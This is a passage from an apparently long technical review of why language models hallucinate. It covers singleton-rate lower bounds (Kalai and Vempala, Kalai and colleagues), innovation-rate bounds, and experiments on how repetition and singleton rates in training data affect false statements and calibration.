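The same reasoning applies to the corpus in which 90 percent of solutions contained random errors. If a problem allows more than nine equally common errors, the correct solution is still more common than any one of them. A more direct test for a preference for truth would be to sample solutions from the model and compare the share that are correct with the share in the corpus.

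Frequency matching and compression are closely related, because a code length is the negative logarithm of a probability. The experiments also suggest that a false system can compete with the true one even if its rules are inconsistent with each other. Krestnikov tried rules that contradict each other algebraically, adding 1 to every sum and subtracting an extra 2 from every difference. Pair accuracy was 49 percent, about the same as with coherent errors. Each problem still had a single predictable wrong answer, so the contradiction between the rules did not help the model tell correct answers from wrong ones.

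Krestnikov added a step to each solution that tested the result, for example by undoing the arithmetic. The discrepancy was always zero after a correct solution and hard to predict after a false one. Pair accuracy rose to 71 percent, compared with 44 percent when the training solutions left out the check. But the average loss includes the characters of the check, so a hard-to-predict number there raises the false solution's loss even if the model finds the false rule no less likely than the correct one. The same models reached only 43 percent on problems without the check, so training with checks had apparently not made them less likely to use the false rule.

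### A small world described in words

To test whether the effect extends beyond mathematics, Krestnikov invented a world of 50 animals, plants, minerals and potions governed by 15 rules. In one description, a fire crystal has a temperature of 250, and the conclusion is that it glows brightly because the temperature exceeds 150. Half of the 100,000 training descriptions had false conclusions. The smallest model's pair accuracy was 57.7 percent when the false conclusions were random inversions of the outcome and 46.6 percent when they followed a consistent set of inverted rules.

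The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. The random condition reached 68.7 percent for minerals and 62.2 percent for plants, but only 51.4 percent for animals and 49.1 percent for potions. In the coherent condition, the true conclusions had lower loss on average, but in fewer than half the pairs, and Krestnikov calls that result inconclusive. Also, if inverting an outcome leaves only one possible false conclusion, true and false conclusions are equally common after any description in both corpora, and neither compression nor frequency matching predicts a gap.

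Another experiment fits both accounts poorly. Krestnikov wrote up to 16 false conclusions for each rule and drew one at random for each false description. With two false conclusions per rule, the true conclusion was twice as common as either false one, yet pair accuracy was only 39.8 percent. With all 16, it rose to 60.0 percent. Krestnikov suggests that a model can memorize incompatible phrases more easily than it can combine incompatible arithmetic rules.

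Scoring by average loss per character may also be partly responsible. Suppose the true conclusion has a probability of 0.5 and is 10 characters long, while a false one has a probability of 0.25 and is 25 characters long. The average loss per character is 0.069 for the true conclusion and 0.055 for the false one, so the false one scores better although it is half as likely. Krestnikov checked other scoring methods only for the main math experiments, where they did not change which side the model favored.

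### Copied errors about arbitrary facts

In mathematics, correct answers have an advantage over scattered errors because a model can learn a rule and apply it to new problems. A birthday follows no rule, so the true date takes as much memory to store as a false one. A model can still favor the true date if it appears more often than any false one. Suppose ten web pages give a person's birthday, and five give the correct date, 7 July. If the other five each give a different wrong date, a model that matches the frequencies assigns 7 July a probability of 50 percent and each wrong date 10 percent. If the other five all copied the same wrong date, the model assigns 50 percent to each of the two dates.

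If eight of ten web pages give the same wrong date for a person's birthday, a model minimizes its loss on such text by assigning that date a probability of 80 percent. Sampling from these probabilities would then usually produce a false answer. The model would be overconfident about the person's real birthday, even though its probabilities correctly predict what web pages say. More training on the same pages would not correct this overconfidence.

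Real pages also differ from one another in ways that Krestnikov's unlabeled solutions did not. If official biographies usually have the right date and gossip sites copy the wrong one, a model can lower its loss by learning which date goes with which kind of page. Its answer to a plain question would then depend on the kind of page the question most resembles.

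## The share of facts seen once as a lower bound on errors

Gaps in a training corpus can make a model's answers wrong even if the corpus contains no mistakes to copy. Kalai and Vempala showed how to estimate this effect from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must generate false statements at a rate at least roughly equal to that share. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know", and *Nature* published the extension in April 2026.

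### What ten draws reveal about the rest

Suppose someone draws ten birthday notices at random from a large archive, and they are about Einstein, Curie, Einstein, Holm, Einstein, Curie, Adeyemi, Einstein, Curie and Brandt. The missing mass is the probability that the next notice is about someone not yet in the sample. It depends on people the sample does not contain, so nobody can calculate it from the sample alone. The Good-Turing estimate of it, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of draws whose subject appears exactly once. Holm, Adeyemi and Brandt each appear once, so the estimate is 3/10.

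The estimate works because each person contributes almost the same amount to the expected missing mass as to the expected share of singletons. If a person is the subject of any one notice with probability p, the chance that they appear in none of N notices is (1 − p)ᴺ, which adds p(1 − p)ᴺ to the expected missing mass. The chance that they appear exactly once is Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which adds p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ to the expected share of singletons. The two contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, and the expected totals differ by at most 1/N.

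The estimate can still be far off by chance with ten draws. With a million draws, it has at least a 95 percent probability of being within about half a percentage point of the missing mass, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use.

The singletons matter only as evidence about what the sample lacks, so the theorems do not imply that a model will get Holm's birthday wrong. A learner with a perfect memory would answer correctly for all five people in the sample but would have no information about the people in the other 30 percent of notices.

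### The original bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that generates statements without a prompt. They assume that each training document contains at most one statement, that all of these are true, and that false statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones. They also assume what they call regularity: given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected frequency in new text. Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

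hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. To measure miscalibration, they group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, average the true probabilities within each group, and calculate how far the model's distribution is from these averages.

New text contains unseen facts at a rate equal to the missing mass, so a calibrated model must assign roughly that much total probability to unseen statements. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot tell which are true, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

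The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. If half of all posts about what somebody had for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. Authors and publishers list books and articles in many places, so references to them should have a low singleton rate, and the bound gives no reason to expect models to invent references. But models have often done so, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

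### Questions with arbitrary answers

The extended theorem uses the arbitrary-facts model, in which right answers are random and independent. Each training example starts with a question c, which occurs with probability μ(c), followed by the right answer with probability α and "I don't know" otherwise. The value of α can differ between questions, and both responses count as valid. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of examples, N. Abstentions count toward N but not as answers.

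To find how many errors a model must make on such questions, Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid responses with recognizing whether a given response is valid. They prove that a model can recognize valid responses well if it generates few errors and its probabilities are calibrated in a certain weak sense. No model can recognize the right answer to an unseen question about an arbitrary fact, so a calibrated model must generate errors.

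### From generating to recognizing

Half of the recognition test consists of responses drawn from the same source as the training data, all of them valid. The other half consists of questions from that source, each paired with a wrong answer picked uniformly at random. A language model can be used as a classifier by counting a response as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/W, where W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays, W is 364.

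Let e be the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, and let T be the set of responses it accepts. Write q(T) for the probability that the model generates a response in T, and p(T) for the probability that the source does. The calibration gap is

δ = |q(T) − p(T)|.

If v is the largest number of valid responses to any question (here 2, the right date and "I don't know"), the theorem is

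error rate ≥ 2e − v/W − δ.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts a wrong answer only if the model gives that answer a probability above 1/W. Each question has at least W wrong answers, which together make up half of the test items for that question, so each makes up at most 1/(2W) of them. The model therefore generates the wrong answers that the classifier accepts at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

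Any valid response that the classifier rejects is in B, the set of responses with a model probability of 1/W or less. These rejected valid responses make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model generates a response in B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ. Each question has at most v valid responses, so they account for at most v/W of that probability. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − v/W, consists of errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

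For example, take many people whose birthdays a model has never seen, and suppose that the source always gives the date and never abstains.

| Model's response to unseen birthdays | Classification errors, e | Gap, δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/365 on every date | 0.50 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| One half on an arbitrary date, the rest spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.997 |
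| Always "I don't know" | 0.50 | 1 | below 0 | 0 |

The bound almost equals the error rate when the model spreads its probability evenly. An overconfident model is wrong just as often, but its large δ weakens the bound. A model that abstains has an even larger δ and makes no errors. A large δ is therefore compatible with either a very high error rate or no errors.

### Why nobody can classify an unseen birthday

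In all three rows, the classifier does no better than a coin toss. Kalai and colleagues prove that this must be so with what they call the key trick. Training cannot depend on the answer to a question that the training data never answered, so we can imagine choosing the answer at random after training has finished. By then, the classifier has already accepted some number m of the 365 dates and rejected the others.

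The right date is then among the rejected ones with probability (365 − m)/365. A random wrong date is among the accepted ones with probability m/365. Each case makes up half of the test, so the expected share of mistakes is

½ × (365 − m)/365 + ½ × m/365 = ½,

whatever m is. Twice the classification error is thus at least about the missing mass, which here means the probability that the next example gives an answer to a question the training data never answered. The singleton rate estimates this missing mass.

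The average could still fall well below one half by luck if a few very common questions made up most of the missing mass, but common questions are unlikely to be missing. In a million examples, there is a less than 0.4 percent chance that even one question that accounts for more than about one in 51,000 examples goes unanswered.

### The bounds in numbers

Putting the pieces together, Kalai and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm satisfies, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

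error rate ≥ sr − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate. They also construct an algorithm with δ = 0 that satisfies, again with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≤ sr − sr/(W + 1) + 13/√N.

The formulas assume that every question has the same number of wrong answers, W, which is true of birthday questions. For a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates, the term 2/W is about 0.005, and the correction for chance in the sample is much larger.

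| Birthday examples, N | Correction for chance | Lower bound, any algorithm | Upper bound, constructed algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none | 0.241 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 − δ | 0.200 |

So the common summary that the error rate is at least the singleton rate holds only approximately, and only for large samples. At a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 0.08, and a calibration gap of 0.08 would remove it. Below about 330,000 examples, the theorem guarantees no minimum at this singleton rate. But the constants come from the proof technique, so a calibrated model's true error rate may be close to 0.20 even with far fewer examples than the theorem needs to guarantee it.

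The bound is also useless when a question has few possible wrong answers. For a true-or-false question, W is 1, so the term 2/W is 2, which is larger than any error rate can be.

### The calibration gap and the loss

The lower bound is informative only if δ is small. To explain why training should make it small, Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the model's probability for every response in T by a factor s and then rescaling everything so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Without prompts, this changes the expected log loss by

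−p(T) ln s + ln(1 − q(T) + s q(T)).

The derivative at s = 1 is q(T) − p(T), whose size is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss. For example, if the model generates responses in T 60 percent of the time and the source does so 50 percent of the time, setting s to 2/3 closes the gap and lowers the loss by 0.02 nats. With prompts, the same argument works if the probabilities are rescaled separately for each question with the same s. A model at a minimum of the loss must therefore have δ = 0 if it is flexible enough to make this adjustment. This is the same kind of condition as the balance property, which makes a model's average prediction match the average answer.

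The condition is weak, because a model that gives every possible text the same probability satisfies it without having learned anything. Like the other arguments about log loss, it concerns the expected loss on new examples, not the training loss.

This difference matters for a model that has memorized its training data and answers unseen questions with near certainty, an extreme case of the overconfidence in the biography experiment. On the training data, q(T) and p(T) are both close to 1, so rescaling does not help. On new data with a missing mass of 0.20, q(T) is still close to 1, but p(T) is only about 0.80. The gap is about 0.20, so the lower bound falls to about zero even though the model is wrong about 20 percent of the time.

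Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor can easily estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and the model's own outputs exceed the threshold. For a model like this one, the auditor would have to use samples it was not trained on, or the estimate would be close to zero.

### The learner that spreads its answers evenly

The algorithm constructed for the upper bound is the ideal learner from the discussion of the biography experiment. It memorizes the answers it has seen and, for the other questions, spreads its probability evenly over the candidate answers. It abstains exactly as often as the source does, with probability 1 − α, so each date for an unseen birthday gets probability α/365.

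The learner's only errors are on unseen questions, where it generates a wrong date with probability α × 364/365. Over all questions, this averages to the missing mass times 364/365, and replacing the missing mass with its estimate gives the upper bound. The calibration gap is zero at every threshold, not just at 1/W. The dates for an unseen person all have the same probability, so either all of them are above the threshold or none are. The total probability of the dates above the threshold is therefore either α for both the learner and the source or zero for both.

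Kalai and Vempala had used a simpler construction for statements without prompts. Their algorithm usually repeats facts from its training data, but at a rate equal to the singleton rate it picks an unseen statement uniformly at random. They describe it as neither efficient nor a good language model, but it shows that nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models in general.

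A learner that put all of α on one arbitrary date for each unseen person would have the same expected error rate as one that spread α evenly. The theorem therefore does not show that a trained network arrives at an even spread, and an error rate near the singleton rate does not show whether a model's false answers come from an even spread of probability or from unwarranted confidence.

### Which questions count

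The error rate in the theorem is an average that weights each question by how often it occurs in the source. The singleton rate has the same weighting because it divides by the number of examples, not the number of distinct facts. In the sample of ten notices, three of the five people appear once, so the estimate for the missing mass is three out of ten, or 30 percent, rather than three out of five, or 60 percent.

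Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. This error rate is a share of questions, which are mostly about famous people, rather than a share of people. If most people never appear in the archive, a model that always answers could be wrong about nearly everybody's birthday and still err on only 20 percent of questions.

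The prediction for real users therefore depends on what they ask. The proof assumes that training examples look like conversations and that each question is as common in training as it will be in use. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, and say that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. That seems likely if users ask about people more obscure than those the corpus covers. But if they ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate could be far below the singleton rate.

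### Must calibrated models hallucinate?

Calibration conflicts with truthfulness only if it is calibration of a particular kind. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper suggests a general conflict, though they caution in the text that hallucination is not inevitable. Suppose that the source always answers, that the missing mass is 0.20, and that a model gives the right answer to every question it has seen and replies "I don't know" to all others, always with probability 1. This model never makes an error, and it is perfectly calibrated by the usual definition because it is right whenever it is certain of an answer.

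Its calibration gap, however, is 0.20, the difference between q(T) and p(T). All of the model's responses are above the threshold, so q(T) is 1. The source gives dates for the unseen people, but the model assigns those dates no probability, so p(T) is 0.80. Such a model is possible. Kalai and colleagues gave the example in 2025 of a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". But such a model predicts the source text poorly, because it predicts "I don't know" where the text gives a date.

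Log loss gives a large penalty for abstaining when the text states an answer. If a model puts 99 percent on "I don't know" for an unseen birthday and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over the dates, its loss is 10.5 nats when the text gives a date, compared with 5.9 if it spreads all its probability evenly over the dates. Maximum-likelihood training therefore leads a model to abstain only as often as its training text does, which is rarely, because writers who do not know a birthday usually leave it out. Kalai and colleagues' claim that aligned models should be poorly calibrated makes sense when calibration is measured by δ, but a model that abstains appropriately can have confidence that closely matches its accuracy.

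A small δ does not guarantee ordinary calibration either. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 90 percent on half of all questions and 30 percent on the other half, and is right 60 percent of the time in each half. Suppose also that only its top answers exceed the threshold. Then q(T) and p(T) are both 0.60, so δ is zero, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points.

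Evidence that base models are calibrated therefore supports the theorem's premise only indirectly. Kalai and Vempala distinguish GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions from the kind their theorem assumes, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measures another kind, the calibration of answer meanings.

If a model cannot abstain, calibration drops out altogether. For questions with one valid response among C options, Kalai and colleagues prove that some threshold always exists for which

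error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × e.

On unseen birthdays, e is one half on average for any threshold, so the error rate is at least 364/365 for every model, calibrated or not. The same theorem also covers errors caused by a poor model rather than by missing facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it, so its prediction after "completely out of" is the same whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". If the two openings are equally common, the model will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, even if both sentences are in its training data.

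### Real text and the assumptions

The theorem assumes that each fact is written in only one way, which is reasonable for a date in a fixed format. In free text, the same birthday may appear twice in different wordings. Counting exact sentences instead of facts would treat these as two singletons and make the singleton rate too high.

The bound also assumes that training examples are independent draws. If newspapers always printed each obituary twice, no birthday in them would be a singleton, although the next obituary would be just as likely to be about somebody new. Removing duplicates from a corpus, as developers often do, can cause the opposite problem. If only one mention of Einstein's birthday remained, it would be a singleton and count as evidence that much is missing from the corpus.

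The assumption that training data contain no errors is a deliberate simplification. Kalai and colleagues expect false statements in the corpus to raise error rates further, so they focus on explaining why models make errors even when the data are correct. The upper bound also assumes perfect memory, which real networks lack. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, for example, fell short of it after training on a single biography per person. Such failures add to the errors on unseen people. However, Kalai and Vempala concede that the complexity of real text, which their model doesn't fully capture, might lower the minimum error rate, for example because documents contain many facts at once.

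The lower bound depends most on the assumption of regularity, which fails whenever unseen statements differ in plausibility. For example, if somebody eats the same lunch every day, tomorrow's lunch is predictable. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces regularity with the assumption that some unseen statements, called the frontier, have a substantial chance of being true. Under the original assumptions, a model gives almost no probability to unseen truths, but with a frontier it makes discoveries as well as errors. If every statement on the frontier has a 10 to 50 percent chance of being true, the model should produce between one and nine falsehoods there for every discovery.

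The share of facts seen once then limits both. If no frontier statement has more than a 50 percent chance of being true and the singleton rate is 0.20, a calibrated model can put at most about 0.10 of its probability on discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, and tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons led to more correct proposals in two families of open-weight models. Birthdays usually have no frontier, because nothing makes one date more plausible than another.

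### Errors without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They return to the setting without prompts and define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Since all training statements are true, any false statement must be new, so the hallucination rate cannot exceed the innovation rate. They also prove that the reverse nearly holds, in that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate.

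They keep the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true but drop the one about equal expected frequencies. If at most K statements are true and U statements are unseen, each unseen statement has at most a K/U chance of being true. On average, then, at least a fraction 1 − K/U of the model's innovation is false, however it distributes its probability. To turn this average into a guarantee, they show that with a probability of at least 1 − γ,

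hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γU)).

A second guarantee is much weaker but more likely to hold. With a probability of at least 1 − K/U, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, at most K of them can be true, so some of the probability must fall on false ones. If it concentrates its probability on a single unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

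To compare the results, suppose that at most 1,000 statements are true, a million are unseen, and the missing mass and the innovation rate are both 0.20. The table leaves out the error in estimating the missing mass and assumes perfect calibration for any bound that depends on calibration.

| Bound | Needs calibration | Minimum hallucination rate | Holds with probability of at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
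| Kalai and Vempala, both regularity assumptions | Yes | 0.16 | 95% |
| Kalai and Vempala, equal chance of truth only | Yes | None, for nine or more documents | 95% |
| Das and Srivastava, from the innovation rate | No | 0.196 | 95% |
| Das and Srivastava, scatter or concentrate | No | 0.0002 | 99.9% |
| Das and Srivastava, from the missing mass | Yes | 0.00018 | 95% |

The bound in the second row quickly becomes uninformative because its correction grows with the size of the corpus. The bounds of Das and Srivastava do not depend on corpus size, so they show that a model that still innovates will hallucinate however much data it is trained on, which the second row leaves open. Their bound from the missing mass is weak, because the last row divides the missing mass by K + 1. Their bound from the innovation rate is much stronger, but the innovation rate is a property of the finished model,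 and the bound does not predict it from the data.

For arbitrary facts, this result separates hallucination from calibration more clearly than the earlier theorems do. Two models with the same innovation rate have the same expected hallucination rate, even if one spreads its probability evenly over unseen statements and the other is sure of a single unseen statement. Giving up calibration lowers that rate only if the model moves probability from new statements to ones it has seen, which include abstentions.

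Under this definition, however, a statement counts as true only if the source of the training data could produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia does not contain would count as a hallucination.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 customer reviews. A person and four language models judged whether the outputs could be reviews. The share of outputs that failed closely tracked the share that was new. But this test measures whether a text is a believable review, not whether its claims are true, and the models were far simpler than modern language models.

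## Testing the bound by changing how often facts repeat

The bounds on hallucination predict that a calibrated model will make more false statements if more of the facts in its training data appear only once. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by building corpora with different singleton rates and counting the false statements that models generated. They tested the original bound, which applies to statements generated without prompts, not the later bound for questions by Kalai and colleagues.

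### Corpora with a known singleton rate

Miao and Kearns started from 20,000 true records in the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each record a number of times drawn from a Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter controls how strongly a few records dominate. They then drew 5,000 records with replacement as the training set. If a few records dominate, the training set has almost no singletons, which are records that appear exactly once. If all 20,000 are equally common, about 78 percent of the draws are singletons.

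They trained a bigram model, which predicts each entry from the one before it, and had it generate 5,000 records. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it was not among the 20,000 true ones, so a true record missing from the training set still counted as true. Because they had built the source, they could also calculate miscalibration directly, using Kalai and Vempala's definition.

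### Where the results depart from the bound

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 0.80, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 0.45. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be this far below the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which was also higher in corpora with more singletons. At the highest singleton rate, the bound holds only if miscalibration is at least about 0.25, after allowing 0.10 for chance in a sample of 5,000.

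A bigram model becomes miscalibrated in this way when an actor appears in only one training record. It gives that record's co-star a probability of 1, so it repeats that record more often than the source would. The biography models showed the same kind of overconfidence about strangers.

Many of the errors probably have little to do with missing facts, because the model picks the year from the genre alone. Suppose a corpus contains two science-fiction films, from 1999 and 2024, and gives each record twice. The singleton rate is zero, yet the model will attach the wrong year half the time. A Pareto distribution with fewer singletons also leaves fewer different films in the training set, so the model has fewer wrong years to choose from. The slope that Miao and Kearns measured may partly reflect this loss of variety.

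Miao and Kearns found that models that use more of the preceding context hallucinate less on the same data. Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with 10,000 short biographies and found that models using the previous three or four entries rarely generated anything new, presumably because three entries are almost always enough to identify the person. Such a model can have a hallucination rate near zero at a high singleton rate without violating the bound, because it is badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense.

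When Miao and Kearns drew the repetition counts from a Gaussian distribution, the singleton rate stayed between 70 and 90 percent, and its correlation with hallucination was much weaker.

They also tested Gemini, a large model from Google, by putting invented statements into its prompt instead of training on them. Each statement described a secret meeting and included a random ten-digit number and a random 16-byte code. With Pareto counts, hallucination rose steadily as the singleton rate went from 10 to 90 percent, but with Gaussian counts there was no relation. Because an unseen code was practically impossible to guess, almost any statement that Gemini did not copy from the prompt was false. The experiment therefore shows that Gemini copies more when its examples repeat more, which is weak evidence about maximum-likelihood training.

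### Repeating some examples on purpose

Since the bound subtracts miscalibration, Miao and Kearns tried to lower hallucination by making the model overconfident in some of its 5,000 training records. For each of these records, they added one to the count of its first entry and to the count of each step from one entry to the next. They then rescaled the counts into probabilities. The singleton rate of the original training set stayed the same.

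To see what the additional weight does, suppose a corpus has two records, "Ana, nurse, Leeds" and "Ben, nurse, York", which are equally common in the source. A bigram model can also generate two new combinations, "Ana, nurse, York" and "Ben, nurse, Leeds".

| Copies of Ana's record | Ana, nurse, Leeds | Ben, nurse, York | New combinations, total | Expected loss on new text (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
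| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.49 |

With ten copies of Ana's record, the model starts with Ana 10 times out of 11 and follows "nurse" with Leeds 10 times out of 11. It generates fewer new combinations, but it almost never generates Ben's true record. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the original corpus would undo this change because it raises the loss on that corpus.

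The benefit also depends on the model generating the subject itself. If a user supplies "Ben, nurse", repetition raises the probability of the wrong city from 50 to 91 percent. The model also assigns Leeds a probability of 91 percent for a nurse the corpus never mentions. In both cases, repetition has replaced an even spread with unwarranted confidence, although the overall hallucination rate has fallen.

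In the film experiment, miscalibration rose sharply when Miao and Kearns doubled the counts of the first 312 records, and it stayed high as they doubled more. Hallucination fell by up to 50 percent, with the largest reductions at high singleton rates. Doubling all 5,000 counts returned both measures to their starting values, because it left the probabilities unchanged.

The sharp initial jump is surprising, because a second copy of 312 records raises their share of the training set only from 6.2 to 11.7 percent. A possible explanation is that the rescaling step in the paper's pseudocode takes probabilities as input, although the text describes counts. If the program added 1 to a probability rather than to a count, the first entry would come from the 312 records more than 99 percent of the time.

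The 2026 *PNAS* version of the paper adds experiments on fine-tuned transformers. Repeating as little as 5 percent of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40 percent, while accuracy stayed about the same. Further ordinary training improved accuracy but left hallucination high. If 5 percent of the examples each appear ten times, they make up about 34 percent of the training text.

Miao and Kearns conclude that developers should reconsider removing duplicates so aggressively. However, every statement in their training sets was true, whereas widely copied web text includes errors. Their results therefore support repeating selected true statements, but not necessarily keeping all the duplicates in a web crawl.

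### Repeating the whole corpus

Repeating every example equally often can change a neural network's predictions, unlike a bigram model's, because each pass adds gradient updates. *Forking* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) analyzes a context that is always followed by the same word in the training data. An idealized gradient step raises that word's logit by η(1 − p), where p is the word's probability and η is the step size. It lowers every other word's logit by η times its own probability. Suppose the word starts at 0.50, two alternatives have 0.25 each, and η is 1. The word's probability becomes 0.68 after one step and 0.77 after two. The alternatives lose probability even if they are equally good continuations that the corpus happened to leave out.

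The strength of this effect depends on the network. Yu and colleagues trained small transformers repeatedly on the same text, some with an added memory that stores a separate vector for each recent pair or triple of tokens. After 2,000 updates, or about six passes through the text, the loss on new text exceeded the training loss by 5.68 nats with this memory and by 0.23 nats without it.

The ordinary transformer even got better at predicting continuations it had not seen. Over the first four passes, its average probability for continuations that occurred only in the validation text rose from 0.013 to 0.06. Its loss on new text began to rise only after the seventh pass. Repeating all the training text equally a few times therefore does not necessarily make a network avoid new statements. However, these continuations are single tokens that grammar or related contexts can help predict, and nothing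 similar helps a model predict a birthday.

### New true statements

The table of nurses also shows that repetition can make new statements less likely even when they are true. If there were another nurse called Ana in York, "Ana, nurse, York" would be a true statement missing from the corpus. Repetition would still lower its probability from 0.25 to 0.08, the same drop as for the false combination.

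When facts are arbitrary, a model that makes fewer new statements gives up almost no correct ones. In Das and Srivastava's replication with biographies, every new statement was false, so the rates of new and false statements were identical. A model can give up more correct statements when it makes scientific proposals, such as the chemical formulas that Uzunoglu and colleagues had models generate. They counted a training example as a singleton if its combination of elements appeared only once. When they tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, both correct new formulas and false ones became more common as the singleton rate rose.

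They also tested the model on materials that entered the database later. At least one of 16 attempts was right for 21.3 percent of these materials when the training data had no singletons, and for 27.8 percent when every training example was a singleton. In another experiment, they kept the number of different element combinations fixed at 5,000, and correct proposals still increased with the singleton rate. Variety alone therefore cannot explain this result, though it could explain the result of the film experiment.

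Repetition weakened this advantage. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained for three or five passes instead of one, calibration error increased with the singleton rate, but correct proposals no longer did. The extra passes helped when there were few singletons, but one pass worked best when there were many. This fits the prediction that repetition reduces discoveries, although the researchers repeated the whole dataset rather than a selected part.

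However, the trade-off between true and false statements is not fixed. On the later materials, 98 to 99 percent of the model's proposals were new regardless of the singleton rate, so training on more singletons could hardly increase the number of new proposals. Instead, a larger share of them was correct. The later materials contained a different mix of elements, so they don't meet the theorem's assumption that training and test examples come from the same source.

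### Counting single mentions in real corpora

These experiments make the direction of the effect plausible for large pretrained models but do not establish its size. A slope measured on film records cannot be applied to a model that learns from web pages, and the singleton rates of real corpora are mostly unknown. Das and Srivastava point out that the training data of commercial models are rarely available. Even with access, counting singletons would require recognizing the same fact in all its wordings.

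Researchers have come closest by counting entities, such as people, places and organizations. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) describes linking names in 2.1 terabytes of training text to knowledge base entries, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated English Wikipedia in more detail. They found 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. Searching for names and aliases instead was much less reliable, with precision as low as 27 percent.

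Such counts are still not singleton rates for facts, since an article can mention a person fifty times but give their birthday only once. The singleton rate is also a share of all mentions, so even a million entities mentioned once each would give a rate of only 0.25 percent.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted how often individual facts appear in Wikipedia by searching for sentences that contain both entities, such as "Boeing 747" and its manufacturer. This method counts sentences that mention both entities without stating the relation, and it misses facts spread over two sentences. A small GPT-2 model trained on the same text answered 83.4 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly when the fact had at least 1,024 matches, and 26.2 percent when it had fewer. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to the results from all their models, and it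 implies about 12 percent accuracy at zero matches. They suggest that the search missed some mentions or that the models made educated guesses, so a question with zero matches is not necessarily unseen.

Christoph and colleagues also began with a list of known facts. Such lists tend to leave out the obscure facts that matter here. *Beyond Scaling* (2025) searched 2.3 billion paragraphs of training text for 12,468 facts from a standard collection and found between 32 and 1,024 matches for nearly half of them. A knowledge base is also an unreliable guide to what is rare in a corpus. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compared how often entities occur in Wikidata and in Dolma, a public training corpus, and found a correlation of only 0.29 between the logarithms of the counts.

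It may be easier to measure the missing mass directly than to count singletons. Yu and colleagues did this for pairs of tokens by checking how often a familiar pair in held-out text had a continuation that it never had in the training text. This happened about 40 percent less often for pairs that were ten times as common. For facts, researchers could draw 1,000 at random from documents held out of a corpus and search the rest of the corpus for each one. If 20 percent were missing, the sampling error would be only about 2.5 percentage points either way. The search would be harder, because every paraphrase it overlooked would make a fact that was in the corpus look missing.

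## Whether base models' confidence matches their accuracy on trivia

The lower bounds on hallucination are informative only for models that are roughly calibrated, and the small networks trained on invented biographies were not calibrated about people absent from their training data. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested whether much larger models are calibrated when they answer real questions in their own words, using more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Base models were well calibrated in nearly all of them when they answered without reasoning first.

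### Fifty answers to one question

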